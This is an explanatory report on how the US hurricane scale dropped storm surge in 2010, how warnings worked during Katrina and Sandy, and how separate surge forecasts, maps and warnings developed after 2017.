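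Official bulletins also compared Katrina to Camille. NASA's *Hurricane Katrina* (2005) quotes the hurricane center's description of Katrina on Sunday as "comparable in intensity to Hurricane Camille of 1969, only larger". The words "only larger" were the important ones for anyone who thought of Camille as the upper limit. The Weather Service's New Orleans office warned the same morning of a storm "rivaling the intensity" of Camille, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *20 years ago, the National Weather Service issued its most chilling warning* (2025). That bulletin predicted that most of the area would be uninhabitable for weeks.

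These are recollections from local people and reporters, mostly from years afterward, and no one counted how many residents stayed because of Camille. They are also about how people remembered a flood, not about the scale. If people had gone by category alone, they would have ranked Katrina on Sunday as equal to Camille.

### The death toll and the levees

Katrina killed 1,392 people, according to the National Hurricane Center's latest count, from January 2023. Earlier versions of its report put the toll at more than 1,800. The revision draws on two studies by Edward Rappaport and a colleague, who used medical logs for more than 1,000 victims in Louisiana and Mississippi. They classed 520 of the deaths as direct, meaning that the storm's forces, such as water or wind, killed the person. Another 565 were indirect, more than half of them from heart and circulatory causes. The cause of the remaining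 307 is unknown. The government estimates the damage at $125 billion in 2005 dollars.

Of the direct deaths, 341 were in Louisiana and 172 in Mississippi. Any judgment of the scale has to treat the two states separately, because levee and floodwall failures made the flood in New Orleans far worse.

In Mississippi, the surge came straight off the Gulf, and Knabb and colleagues think it probably caused the vast majority of the state's deaths. Around St. Louis Bay, the water was at least 12 feet above the top of the Category 3 surge range, so the category understated the danger to anyone who relied on it.

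Most of New Orleans probably had only Category 1 or 2 winds. The surge was 15 to 19 feet on the eastern side, where it overtopped long sections of levee, and 10 to 14 feet along the southern shore of Lake Pontchartrain. The lakeshore surge was close to the original scale's figure for a Category 3, but floodwalls on two canals leading from the lake, at 17th Street and London Avenue, broke before the water reached their tops.

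About 80 percent of New Orleans flooded, in places to a depth of 20 feet. IPET, the federal task force that investigated the failures, concluded that breaches in levees and floodwalls accounted for about two-thirds of the floodwater in St. Bernard Parish and the part of New Orleans east of the Mississippi, and for half of the economic losses. PI Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina* reproduces the finding. Most breaches began when water poured over a levee and eroded it from behind, so a lower surge would have caused fewer of them.

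No surge forecast, in feet or by category, could have warned residents that a floodwall would fail before the water reached its top. Mayfield told Congress that he had warned of overtopping but, contrary to some news reports, had not predicted breaches. Engineers were responsible for the levees' design standard and had based it on a model storm older than the scale. The official count cannot show how many of Louisiana's dead would have lived if the walls had held. Knabb and colleagues only presume that most of them died from the surge flooding in and around New Orleans and its aftermath.

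### The trial of 2009

The scale did not change quickly after Katrina. The Weather Service's 2006 assessment of its own performance put Katrina's maximum surge at 26 to 28 feet, while an appendix reprinted the original scale, which listed a surge of 9 to 12 feet for a Category 3.

Michael Brennan, a specialist at the hurricane center, told the boating magazine Soundings that by the spring of 2010 the revision had been under way for "the past couple years". It would therefore have started around 2008, the year of Hurricane Ike. Chris Landsea, the center's science and operations officer, led the team of nine. Timothy Schott, of Weather Service headquarters, was the contact for comments. The other members were Walt Zaleski, Mark Willis, Bill Ward, Harvey Thurm, Arthur Taylor, Jeffrey Lorens and Gene Hafele.

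On May 18, 2009, the National Weather Service announced that it would test a scale without surge for one season and take comments from June 1 to November 30. It wrote in *Soliciting Comments for Experimental Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale Revision Through November 30 2009* (2009) that the surge ranges were "frequently incorrect" and could mislead people preparing for a storm. It had already consulted a federal subcommittee on disaster reduction that represented 20 departments and agencies, as well as private and non-governmental organizations.

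A longer description of the trial, the National Weather Service's *Experimental Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2009), calls the inclusion of surge "scientifically inaccurate" and uses Ike, Charley and Katrina as examples. The passage on Ike contains the best evidence that the scale affected what people did. Forecasters had predicted an extreme surge for the Texas coast in their regular bulletins, but emergency managers reported that many residents said they would not evacuate because the storm was only a Category 2 or 3.

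NOAA (2010) said it had based its decision partly on an assessment of public responses to the proposal, but did not report how many it received or what share were in favor. It quoted one supporter, Al Goodman of the Mississippi Emergency Management Agency, who applauded the decision to "decouple storm surge predictions" from the scale. He cited Katrina, whose expected and actual surge both belonged to a higher category than its wind.

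### What changed in February 2010

The National Weather Service issued its notice on February 17, 2010, and the wind scale came into use that season. The agency removed the surge ranges, the statements about flooding and the central pressure ranges from the categories, but left the wind ranges unchanged.

The original scale already assigned categories by wind speed, so removing surge did not change any storm's rating. Katrina is still a Category 3 at its Louisiana landfall, Ike a Category 2 and Charley a Category 4. The original scale also listed a predicted surge for each category, which the Weather Service removed because it was so often wrong.

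Some later accounts, including a blog post from the American Meteorological Society, incorrectly date the removal to 2012. The mistake most likely comes from a small adjustment the Weather Service made to the wind ranges in May 2012 to fix a rounding problem. Anyone using the wrong date to compare storms would place Hurricane Irene, which struck the East Coast in 2011, under the older version of the scale. The error could also suggest that Hurricane Sandy, in October 2012, prompted the change.

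While removing storm surge from the scale, the team also rewrote the descriptions of wind damage. Five specialists (Forrest Masters, Peter Vickery, Bruce Harper, Mark Powell and Tim Reinhold) prepared engineering guidance on the damage to expect, and Tim Marshall wrote a separate study of how buildings perform in hurricanes. The trial version, the National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale (Experimental)*, had kept its descriptions short. The final text distinguishes older mobile homes from newer ones and badly built houses from good ones, and it has entries for apartment blocks, industrial buildings, masonry walls and the water supply. Landsea told a reporter that the original scale had not covered broken glass from high-rise buildings, which had since become much more common on Florida's coast.

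The summary wording for each category became more severe, even though the winds were the same.

| Category | Damage, original scale as printed in 2006 | Summary in the 2009 trial | Summary in the 2010 wind scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Damaging winds | Very dangerous winds, some damage |
| 2 | Moderate | Very strong winds, widespread damage | Extremely dangerous winds, extensive damage |
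| 3 | Extensive | Dangerous winds, extensive damage | Devastating damage |
| 4 | Extreme | Extremely dangerous winds, devastating damage | Catastrophic damage |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic damage | Catastrophic damage |

The description "extensive" damage moved from Category 3 to Category 2, and "catastrophic" now starts at Category 4. Category 1 storms, once described as causing "minimal" damage, became "very dangerous". Categories 4 and 5 have the same summary, and only their longer descriptions differ. According to Schott and colleagues, damage generally rises about fourfold with each category.

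The team also changed the historical examples. Each example in the trial version gave a hurricane and its peak wind at landfall. The final text names a place that had winds of that category and often gives the category for nearby areas. For instance, Ivan brought Category 3 winds to the shore at Gulf Shores, Alabama, in 2004 and Category 2 winds to the rest of the city. The revised scale was therefore more specific about wind than the old one, but coastal residents had to look elsewhere for information about flooding.

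### The agency's reasons and the main objection

Schott and colleagues write that the change was meant to reduce public confusion about what the categories mean for people on the coast and to make the scale "more scientifically defensible".

The scientific reason is the stronger of the two. Keeping the surge column and widening its ranges to make them accurate would not have worked. The range for Category 3 would have had to run from about 8 feet, for Dennis in 2005, to 28 feet, for Katrina in the same year. Category 2 would have had to reach 15 or 20 feet to include Ike, and Category 4 would have had to start at about 7 feet to include Charley. Ranges that wide overlap almost completely, so a resident who knew the category would have learned almost nothing about the likely height of the surge.

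The evidence of public confusion is weaker. It consists largely of what emergency managers reported after Ike, and it includes no figure for how many people reasoned that way or would have left if the category had been higher. It is also unclear whether those residents had ever seen the surge column. They may have assumed that a Category 2 storm was moderate, in which case removing the column would not change their minds.

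Critics' more basic complaint was that the category, the one fact about a hurricane that nearly everyone hears, has not accounted for storm surge since 2010. Mayfield told Congress in 2005 that surge had caused most of the country's deaths from tropical cyclones. Knabb and colleagues note that inland floods from rain had killed more people than surge in the few decades before Katrina, but they regard surge as the greatest potential cause of mass death in a single hurricane. The criticism has continued, and University of Georgia Extension's *Is it time for a new hurricane scale* (2025) describes a proposal from a University of South Florida scientist and her team for a scale that would include surge and rain as well as wind.

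Jamie Rhome, of the hurricane center's storm surge unit, acknowledged that the scale alone does not adequately communicate a hurricane's hazards, according to Eos' *Does U.S. Hurricane Rating Scale Get the Danger Right*. He said his team was de-emphasizing the scale.

But the original scale was a poor solution to the problem the critics describe. Someone in Galveston who consulted it before Ike would have read that the surge would be 6 to 8 feet and might have felt safe on ground that ended up under water. That person would have been better off with no number. The loss was greater on coasts where the old ranges were about right, because residents there gave up a rough figure that was easy to remember.

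In its 2010 notice, the Weather Service promised to state the surge directly by including estimates of inundation, "when appropriate", in the hurricane center's public advisories and local offices' statements. Its forecasts had given the water's height above ground level since the 2009 season. Surge forecasts could already be accurate in 2005, when the Katrina advisories came within a foot of the highest surge a full day ahead.

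Hurricane Ike complicates this answer. Its advisories also included a forecast of serious surge, yet people told emergency managers that they would stay because of the category. A correct surge forecast in an advisory does little for someone who has heard only the category on television. After the surge column was removed, the category no longer contradicted the surge forecast, but it was still much better known.

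### Why there was no surge scale

A second scale, with categories for surge alone, could have met the objection. In Claims Journal's *Hurricane Scale No Longer Has Storm Surge, Inland Flooding Estimates* (2010), Landsea called the idea impractical because surge depends on the coast as well as the storm. He said Ike would have produced only about 8 feet of surge at Daytona Beach, on Florida's Atlantic coast, where the water offshore is deeper. That would have been within the old range for a Category 2, unlike the surge Ike produced where it actually made landfall.

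Landsea's argument applies to any scale that gives a storm a single surge category wherever it goes. It has less force against a scale that grades the surge forecast for each stretch of coast. Such a scale is possible, but forecasters would first have to work out the expected height in feet at every point, and could then just publish those heights. A category, expressed as a word or a color, would be easier to remember but less detailed. According to Eos, the hurricane center chose to build separate surge forecasts and warnings instead of a new scale.

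That work had barely begun when the wind scale took effect. In May 2010 the center was considering a storm surge warning in addition to its wind warnings. Its director, Bill Read, pointed out that places outside a hurricane warning could still be at risk from surge, but he expected no decision for two or three years. The warning did not come into regular use until 2017. Until then, the scale described only wind, official warnings were defined by wind, and the surge forecast appeared in the text of the advisory.

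## Hurricane Sandy and the lack of a surge warning

Hurricane Sandy flooded the coasts of New Jersey and New York on October 29, 2012, in the third hurricane season under the wind-only scale. Forecasters predicted its surge fairly well, but no surge warning existed for them to issue. They also chose not to issue a hurricane warning north of North Carolina, because they expected Sandy to stop being a hurricane before it got there.

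### A very wide storm with Category 1 winds

Sandy hit Jamaica as a Category 1 hurricane on October 24 and eastern Cuba as a Category 3 early the next day. It then weakened over the Bahamas. According to *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Sandy* (Blake, Kimberlain and colleagues, 2013), the average reach of its tropical-storm-force winds roughly doubled after Cuba, even as the storm briefly fell below hurricane strength. Before U.S. landfall, those winds spanned about 870 nautical miles (1,000 miles), the widest for any Atlantic tropical cyclone in records that begin in 1988.

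On the morning of October 29, Sandy's winds rose to 85 knots over the Gulf Stream, making it a low Category 2 hurricane. The storm then crossed colder water and came ashore near Atlantic City, New Jersey, at about 7:30 p.m. with winds of 70 knots (80 mph) and a central pressure of 945 millibars. Its winds were in the Category 1 range, though its pressure would have been in the Category 3 range on the original scale.

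By then Sandy was officially a post-tropical cyclone, no longer a hurricane, and so had no hurricane category. A tropical cyclone gets most of its energy from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses near the center, while an ordinary winter storm gets most of its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In seven hours that day, the surface temperature near Sandy's center dropped from 25°C to 17°C. The thunderstorms around the center died out, and a front wrapped into the core. Blake and colleagues date the change to 5 p.m., two and a half hours before landfall, and write that it had no effect on the surge at the coast.

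### The forecast and the flood

The National Hurricane Center issued its first surge forecast for the region at 11 a.m. on Saturday, October 27, about 56 hours before landfall. It predicted inundation of 4–8 feet above ground along the coasts of New Jersey, New York and Connecticut. It raised the forecast for the area around New York Harbor to 5–10 feet early on Sunday and to 6–11 feet later that morning. That night the National Hurricane Center (2012) put "life-threatening storm surge" in the headline of an advisory that gave Sandy's wind as 75 mph, at the bottom of Category 1.

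The water reached about 9 feet deep around the harbor and 5 to 6 feet on the Jersey Shore and in Connecticut. The first forecast was therefore right for most of the coast but about a foot too low for the harbor, and the center corrected it more than a day ahead.

At the Battery, on the southern tip of Manhattan, the surge was 9.4 feet, about twice the surge the original scale listed for a Category 1. The storm tide beat the previous record, from 1992, by more than 4 feet. Kings Point, on Long Island Sound, had a higher surge of 12.65 feet, but its storm tide was only 3 inches above the Battery's, so the surge there must have peaked when the tide was low. If it had peaked at high tide, the flood there would have been several feet deeper.

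Sandy directly killed 72 people in the United States, 41 through storm surge and 20 through falling trees. Blake and colleagues count at least 87 further deaths caused indirectly, about 50 of them linked to long power cuts in cold weather. They estimate the damage at about $50 billion and say that surge and waves caused the vast majority of the damage to houses. Only one weather station in the country reported sustained hurricane-force winds, and its instrument stood well above the standard height.

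### How forecasters decided against a hurricane warning

Under the rules in 2012, a hurricane warning could apply only to a tropical cyclone. When a storm became post-tropical, the hurricane center had to cancel the warning and end its advisories, and local Weather Service offices took over with warnings for high wind and coastal flooding. Forecasters expected Sandy to become post-tropical before landfall but didn't know when. In Scientific American's *Why the National Hurricane Center Stopped Its Warnings on Sandy*, Chris Landsea, who had led the redesign of the scale, said the change could have come two days before landfall, one day before, or at the coast.

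The Weather Service began discussing the problem with emergency managers five days before landfall. The managers strongly preferred that the type of warning not change once it was in force, because a change might come in the middle of an evacuation. At least one governor agreed.

Blake and colleagues describe three options that the agency rejected. The first was to issue hurricane warnings and replace them when Sandy became post-tropical, as the rules required, but the emergency managers feared this. The second was to keep calling Sandy a hurricane after it had stopped being one, perhaps for a day or two. Landsea said the center's credibility "would have gone in the tank". The third was to call the storm post-tropical and leave the hurricane warning up. Nobody had tested that procedure, and forecasters worried that it would break the software that passes warnings on to the public.

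On Friday, October 26, the agency decided to use non-tropical warnings from the start everywhere north of Duck, North Carolina. The local office in Mount Holly, New Jersey, had already issued a gale watch, a non-tropical alert, for the state's coastal waters, according to the National Weather Service's assessment of its own work, *Hurricane/Post-Tropical Cyclone Sandy, October 22–29, 2012* (2013). The hurricane center said this forced it to decide 6 to 12 hours sooner, but it turned down an offer to cancel the watch.

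Local Weather Service offices issued high wind watches more than 60 hours before landfall, but these alerts were harder to find than a hurricane warning. The hurricane center's website received 89 percent of the traffic to Weather Service sites during the storm, and its map of Sandy did not show the local offices' warnings. New York and New Jersey did not use the Emergency Alert System or automatic phone alerts for high wind and coastal flood warnings. Broadcasters also told the agency that such warnings were so common in the Northeast that they were unlikely to alarm anyone.

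The rule about tropical status was a second requirement, separate from the wind category. It would have ended a hurricane warning when Sandy became post-tropical even if the storm had still had Category 3 winds. If the change had come three hours later, Sandy would have made landfall as a Category 1 hurricane with the same surge. Landsea said that starting with hurricane warnings might have worked if forecasters had known the change would come so close to landfall.

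### The assessment of May 2013

NOAA set up the assessment team in December 2012. Seven of its ten members worked for NOAA, and the others came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a federal medical university. The team interviewed forecasters, emergency managers and 13 media organizations. It couldn't survey the public itself because federal approval for a questionnaire can take months or years. Instead, it relied on two telephone surveys by outside researchers.

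Emergency managers, broadcasters and Weather Service forecasters asked for maps of where the water would go. A forecast of 6 to 11 feet above ground applied to the lowest land along a long stretch of shore, and residents had to work out what it meant for their own street. One media representative complained that no warning had included anything like "Staten Island will flood up to Beach Street".

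Offices and agencies also measured the same flood from different starting points. At the Battery, the peak was 14.06 feet above the low-tide level used in tide tables, but 9.0 feet above the high-tide level at which land begins to flood. Surveyors' marks nearby were 11 to 11.5 feet above a third reference level, and a few blocks inland, at One World Trade Center, the water was 4.7 feet deep. The team found that the different levels confused even Weather Service staff, and recommended a single reference level for all surge forecasts.

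Emergency managers wanted surge forecasts more than 36 hours ahead, even if less certain, because hospitals and similar facilities take a long time to evacuate. The team recommended providing surge information at least 48 hours before strong winds arrive. It also noted that a shift in a storm's track only 12 hours before landfall can change the surge at one place by 10 feet or more. Earlier forecasts would therefore have to cover a wide range of possible depths.

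The hurricane center's storm surge unit had one full-time federal employee, supported by contractors, and the agency had two people developing its surge models. The team asked for three forecasters and three developers. It also found that the entire Weather Service had only one employee with a doctorate-level education in a social science, and recommended hiring at least one more. The New York office had a vacancy for an information technology officer, so it could not supply the color-coded hazard briefing it had designed for the city.

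The team gave detailed surge maps the highest priority of the 23 recommendations and wanted them in place by the 2014 season. It also supported a separate surge warning. NOAA said it was preparing a plan to carry out the recommendations.

The assessment describes one case in which specific advice clearly helped. The Weather Service had sent a coastal flooding specialist to Connecticut's emergency operations center. With his help, the state moved about $100 million worth of new commuter rail cars out of a yard likely to flood in the surge. In Kearny, New Jersey, up to 7 feet of water flooded a rail operations center and damaged as many as 74 locomotives and 294 rail cars, according to Blake and colleagues. It isn't clear what advice New Jersey's transit agency had received, so the comparison shows how much damage the surge could do more than it explains why New Jersey's trains were damaged.

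### The new rule for post-tropical storms

Before the assessment came out, the National Weather Service broadened its definitions of hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings in a notice dated April 4, *Change in Tropical Cyclone Watch and Warning Definitions to Include Post-Tropical Cyclones* (2013). From June 1, forecasters could issue these alerts for a post-tropical cyclone or keep them in force after a storm became one. The hurricane center could also continue its advisories if the storm was still a serious threat and handing it over to another office would disrupt service.

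The new rule let forecasters call a storm like Sandy post-tropical and keep the hurricane warning up, which they had been afraid to do in 2012. It did not create a surge warning. In the draft wording published by Live Science, a hurricane warning still required expected winds of at least 74 mph, although dangerously high water could then keep it in force. A slightly weaker storm with the same surge would have had a tropical storm warning at most. The agency was considering a separate proposal for surge warnings, with a target date of 2015.

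### How much each part contributed

The wind scale probably did the least harm. Forecasters did not use it to predict Sandy's surge, and the old surge column would have made matters worse by suggesting a surge of 4 to 5 feet for an 80 mph wind. The category still mattered in New York's evacuation plans. According to the city, Zone A, which it evacuated for Sandy, was the area designated for evacuation in a Category 1 hurricane. The flood extended beyond that zone.

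The classification rule did more harm, mainly by confusing officials and the media. On October 27, Mayor Michael Bloomberg told New Yorkers that Sandy was "not expected to be a tropical storm or hurricane-type surge". He expected the water to rise slowly and be less dangerous than a sudden surge. Freedman (2013), in *Panel Finds Flaws with NWS Guidance on Sandy's Surge*, writes that the mayor played down the threat partly because forecasters did not expect Sandy to be a hurricane at landfall. That night, the hurricane center phoned the city's emergency managers with a higher surge forecast, which they later called an eye-opener. Bloomberg ordered the evacuation the next day.

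The city disputes that confusion caused the delay. Its emergency management office told Freedman that the key reason for the order was the increase in the surge forecast, from 4–8 feet on Saturday to 6–11 feet on Sunday. That explains the timing of the order, but not why the mayor thought the type of storm made the surge less dangerous. People interviewed for the assessment said one of the biggest surprises was how fast the water came in.

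Survey evidence gives little support to Weather Underground's argument that the lack of hurricane warnings quite possibly led to deaths, because the public takes far more notice of them than of other warnings. In March 2013, researchers interviewed 607 adults in surge-prone parts of New York City and New Jersey. Of those who believed they had been under a hurricane watch or warning, 58 percent said they had been very concerned, compared with 56 percent of those who thought another kind of warning was in force. About as many said they had evacuated for Sandy (33 percent) as for Hurricane Irene in 2011 (30 percent), when hurricane warnings were in force.

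People gave these answers five months after the storm, when many no longer remembered what kind of storm it had been. Only 39 percent of those who thought there had been no warning said they had been very concerned. They may have been less worried because they missed the warnings, or the reverse may be true. If the first explanation is right, leaving the warnings off the hurricane center's map may have mattered more than what the warnings were called.

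Residents' choices had a large effect in New York City. The city ordered 375,000 people to evacuate (Gibbs and Holloway, 2013, *Hurricane Sandy After Action Report and Recommendations*), but a city survey of 509 Zone A residents found that only about a third left (WNYC, 2013, *City*). WNYC also reports that 71 percent knew about the order and stayed, but that can't be a share of all residents if a third left, so it may be the share who knew about the order. Sandy killed 43 people in the city, the overwhelming majority of them in Zone A, which the city had told people to leave.

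But people who stayed had only a rough idea of what was coming. In the March survey, 84 percent rated the weather forecast good or excellent, yet 79 percent said the surge in their area was worse than they had expected. They had also heard the mayor's reassurance the day before the order, and many had come through Irene without damage. The way forecasters and officials presented the surge is therefore probably most to blame, though no survey can show how many more people would have left if they had seen a map.

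Officials misjudged the flood too. The city told hospitals in Zone A to discharge patients who could safely go home and keep the rest. Flooding and power cuts later forced five hospitals and about 30 residential care facilities to evacuate. Moving frail patients is itself dangerous, so the city needed to know which buildings were likely to flood or lose power, information that a hurricane warning would not have provided.

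## Separate storm surge forecasts and warnings

Since 2017, US forecasters have issued watches and warnings for storm surge separately from those for wind. They also publish a map of how deep the water could get at each place on a threatened coast. The surge alerts and the map both rely on P-Surge (Probabilistic Tropical Storm Surge), a system that runs the SLOSH surge model hundreds of times for slightly different versions of the same hurricane.

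### Running hundreds of versions of a storm

A surge calculation that uses only the most likely track can put the worst flooding in the wrong place. UCAR, a consortium of US universities that study the atmosphere, gives an example in a training lesson. Twelve hours before a major hurricane came ashore near Mobile Bay, Alabama, a single SLOSH run based on the official forecast showed up to 14 feet of water in the upper bay and only 2 to 3 feet around Pensacola, Florida, farther east. The hurricane then grew and moved slightly east of its forecast track, and the water reached 2 to 4 feet in Mobile Bay and nearly 8 to 12 feet in the Pensacola area.

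From the same official forecast, P-Surge gave a 60 to 70 percent chance of at least 8 feet of surge around Mobile Bay and a 50 to 60 percent chance around Pensacola. It still ranked the two places in the wrong order, but an emergency manager in Pensacola would have had good reason to evacuate low ground. The hurricane was probably Ivan (2004), which Gonzalez and Taylor (2018) use for a similar comparison in *Development of the NWS' Probabilistic Tropical Storm Surge Model*.

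*Operational Storm Surge Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center* (Penny, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system builds its set of storms. It starts from the center's official forecast and varies it by the typical errors in such forecasts over the past five years. The system uses three intensities: the official forecast, which counts for 40 percent of the result, and a weaker and a stronger storm, set at the 15th and 85th percentiles of past errors, which count for 30 percent each.

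The system also uses three storm sizes and seven forward speeds, which brings the number of combinations for each track to 63. The total is usually between 200 and 1,200 runs, which means about 3 to 19 tracks. Compact hurricanes need the most tracks because, two days ahead, the spacing between tracks equals the distance from the storm's center to its strongest winds. Wider spacing could miss a small storm's surge.

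The tracks cover about 90 percent of past errors to the left and right of the forecast. They spread wider than the cone on television weather maps, which contains the storm's center only two-thirds of the time. For an Atlantic storm in 2026, the cone extends 62 nautical miles to each side of the two-day forecast position, according to the National Hurricane Center (2026). A town outside the cone can therefore have a high surge in some of the runs.

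More detailed surge models exist, but SLOSH can complete thousands of runs within an hour. Penny and colleagues consider this speed worth the loss of detail because the largest error in a surge forecast generally comes from the storm forecast, not from the surge model's calculations.

P-Surge used to calculate a storm's starting size from its wind and central pressure, and the result often differed considerably from the hurricane center's own estimate. Since September 2020 it has used the hurricane center's estimate instead. In May 2021 the developers added a forecast of how the size will change, based on 1,649 observations from 2001 to 2019. In their equation for 36 hours ahead, a storm with a 10 percent higher peak wind has its strongest winds about 11 percent closer to the storm's center, all else being equal. When they reran forecasts for 25 past storms, the new method detected more of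 the flooding at most probability levels and gave more reliable probabilities.

### From the runs to the depth on one street

The chance that water will exceed a given height is the combined weight of the model runs in which it does. In the invented example below, a hurricane is two days from land, and the street is 3 feet above the model's reference level for height.

| Water height above the reference level (feet) | Weight of the runs with this height | Chance of higher water | Depth on the street (feet) |
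|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | dry |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 22% | 33% | 3 |
| 8 | 15% | 18% | 5 |
| 10 | 8% | 10% | 7 |
| 12 | 6% | 4% | 9 |
| 14 | 4% | 0% | 11 |

The hurricane center's Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map uses the height that the water has a 10 percent chance of exceeding, which is 10 feet in this example. The street is on ground 3 feet high, so the map shows 7 feet of water there. The median depth is only 3 feet, and the street has a one in five chance of staying dry. At a nearby house on ground 8 feet high, the map would show 2 feet of water.

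The map shows more than 1 foot of water above ground in blue, more than 3 feet in yellow, more than 6 in orange and more than 9 in red. The street would be orange and the house blue. The map is in effect the location-by-location surge scale that the 2010 redesign did not include. It does not distinguish depths above 9 feet, so 10 feet and 25 feet are both red.

UCAR defends the 10 percent level in its lesson by arguing that people who prepare for the depth on the map will be well prepared nine times out of ten. The National Weather Service has argued that even a 5 percent chance can justify preparing, because the consequences of being unprepared are so severe. For a household deciding purely on cost, preparing for a 10 percent risk is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss more than ten times the expense.

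The map combines depths from different simulated runs of the hurricane, though people can easily mistake it for a picture of the coming flood. One town's depth may come from runs in which the hurricane makes landfall to the west, and another's from runs in which it makes landfall to the east, so no single storm would flood both that badly. The real flood will usually cover much less ground than the map shows. On a long coast, though, the chance that the water exceeds the mapped depth somewhere is higher than 10 percent, because the 10 percent chance applies to each point separately.

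The public advisory gives a different number, the highest inundation forecasters expect anywhere along a long stretch of shore. The forecast of 6 to 11 feet for New York during Sandy was a number of this kind. The National Hurricane Center cautions in *Storm surge watch & warning to become operational in 2017* that the map and the advisory will differ. The advisory's figure is short enough for a news bulletin, but residents need the map to find the forecast for a particular street.

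When a forecast gives surge as depth above ground, residents don't have to calculate the depth from their home's elevation, which few know. UCAR cites a survey by Jay Baker of Florida State University, in which only 14 percent of the people questioned in coastal Florida knew the elevation of their home. Another 55 percent would not guess, 19 percent guessed too high and 12 percent guessed too low. Those who guessed too high would underestimate the depth of the water if they were given only its height above sea level.

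The map also omits waves, flooding from rain, river flow and levee failures, according to AMWA, an association of US water utilities. The National Hurricane Center's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) says that some areas behind levees, including those protected by the rebuilt system around New Orleans, appear only as a hatched pattern, because the depth of water that comes over a levee is hard to predict. If a storm like Katrina struck again, the map would therefore give no depth for much of the area where Katrina killed the most people.

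### From trial map to official warning

NOAA first offered P-Surge for public comment in May 2006, nine months after Katrina. NOAA's *Public Notices* lists the first official product in June 2008. That product gave the chance of a surge above 5 feet but did not yet include the tide. Official probabilities for surge and tide together, including depths above ground, followed in July 2014.

The flooding map first appeared as a trial during Hurricane Arthur in 2014, according to a notice from Collier County, Florida. This experimental version met the deadline from the Sandy assessment, and the map became official in 2016.

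The official storm surge watch and warning took a year longer, beginning on or around June 1, 2017, more than four years after Sandy. In 2015 and 2016, the National Hurricane Center posted a prototype on its website. According to the center's *Prototype Storm Surge Watch/Warning Graphic* (2017), the prototype had no official standing as a watch or warning, but Jamie Rhome, who led the center's surge team, told Claims Journal in 2015 that people should still act on it.

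### Why surge has its own warning

People have to leave to escape deep water, but most can shelter from wind. Rick Knabb, a former director of the hurricane center, told ClickOrlando that for surge "you evacuate", while for wind people should find a strong building outside the flood-prone area. People cannot tell from a hurricane warning alone which of the two hazards they face, so someone in a solid house 10 miles inland might evacuate unnecessarily, and someone in an equally solid house on the beach might stay despite the risk of surge.

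Unnecessary evacuation also carries risks. Brennan, Brown and Pope report in *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater* that, of the indirect deaths from US tropical cyclones between 2013 and 2022, 16 percent came from traffic accidents and 5 percent were related to evacuation. These figures do not show how many of the victims could safely have stayed at home.

Surge and wind also arrive at different places and times. A warning that depended on wind would have come too late in Ike and possibly not at all in Sandy.

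*Advances in Storm Surge Modeling, Forecasting, and Warnings* (Rhome, Fritz and colleagues, 2018) reports that emergency managers and broadcasters overwhelmingly supported a separate surge warning with detailed maps. It also lists reasons people hesitate to leave: they do not understand what surge can do, cannot picture it happening to their own home, or compare the storm with an earlier one. A separate warning most directly addresses the lack of understanding. It probably does less to persuade people who judge the storm by the last hurricane, when they stayed dry.

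### What a surge watch or warning means

A storm surge watch means that life-threatening inundation is possible in the area, usually within 48 hours. A warning means there is a danger of it, usually within 36 hours. Forecasters can issue either one earlier if strong winds are likely to shorten the time for evacuation. They can also include places that will probably stay dry but could be cut off by water.

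The National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Watch/Warning Graphic* sets the threshold for life-threatening inundation at 3 feet of water above ground, though this may change as the agency learns more. The watch and warning definitions give no minimum probability. Forecasters at the center and in local offices start from P-Surge and adjust the watch or warning area for factors it leaves out, such as river flow, breaking waves and the state of flood barriers. They also try to avoid removing a place in one advisory and adding it back in the next.

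The warning has no levels, so a street expecting 3 feet of water and one expecting 15 get the same alert. Unlike the hurricane category, though, the 3-foot threshold applies to the depth of water where people live.

Forecasters draw storm surge watch and warning areas on a grid with squares 2.5 km wide instead of covering whole counties. The National Weather Service's *Addition of Tropical Cyclone Storm Surge Watches and Warnings for the Atlantic* (2017) explains that phone alerts cover a larger area than the one drawn on the grid, though only the parts of each forecast zone where surge can reach. The codes that trigger weather radios cover a larger area still. Some people on high ground will therefore get an alert even though they are outside the mapped area.

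The new warning fixed two of the problems from Sandy. It covers post-tropical cyclones and storms without hurricane-force winds, and it can trigger phone alerts and the Emergency Alert System. Since 2017, forecasters have also been able to issue watches and warnings for a disturbance that has not yet become a tropical cyclone but could bring dangerous conditions to land within 48 hours.

### The forecasts in recent hurricanes

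Hurricane Laura, which struck Louisiana in August 2020, is a good test of the method because the official forecast had a large error. About 42 hours before landfall, forecasters expected Laura to come ashore near the Texas border with 100-knot winds. According to Penny and colleagues, it landed about 30 nautical miles farther east, near Cameron, with 130-knot winds. A single SLOSH run based on the forecast put the greatest danger west of Cameron, but the worst flooding was mainly to the east. The 10 percent map showed more than 9 feet of water possible from southeast Texas to Vermilion Bay, Louisiana, a stretch that included the worst-flooded area.

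As a result, the surge warning for Laura covered a wide stretch of coast, from San Luis Pass, Texas, to the mouth of the Mississippi River, roughly 350 miles in a straight line. Most people under it did not get the worst of the surge, and some may take the next warning less seriously.

The hurricane center's surge forecasts were on the high side for Irma, Ian and Helene. Before Irma in 2017, it forecast 10 to 15 feet of water above ground in southwest Florida, and the peak was about 6 to 10 feet. For Ian in 2022, it forecast 12 to 18 feet around Fort Myers, where the water reached about 10 to 15 feet. For Helene in September 2024, it forecast up to 20 feet in the Big Bend, a thinly populated part of Florida's Gulf coast, and the peak was about 15 feet. Forecasting too much water is safer than forecasting too little, but people who evacuate and return to find the surge was much lower than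 forecast may be less willing to leave the next time.

A small shift in a hurricane's track can greatly change the surge at a given place. In October 2024, two weeks after Helene, the National Hurricane Center warned that Hurricane Milton could bring 10 to 15 feet of surge to Tampa Bay. Milton came ashore just south of the bay, so its winds blew water out of the bay, and the surge hit the coast farther south. A landfall slightly farther north could have brought the predicted surge to the bay.

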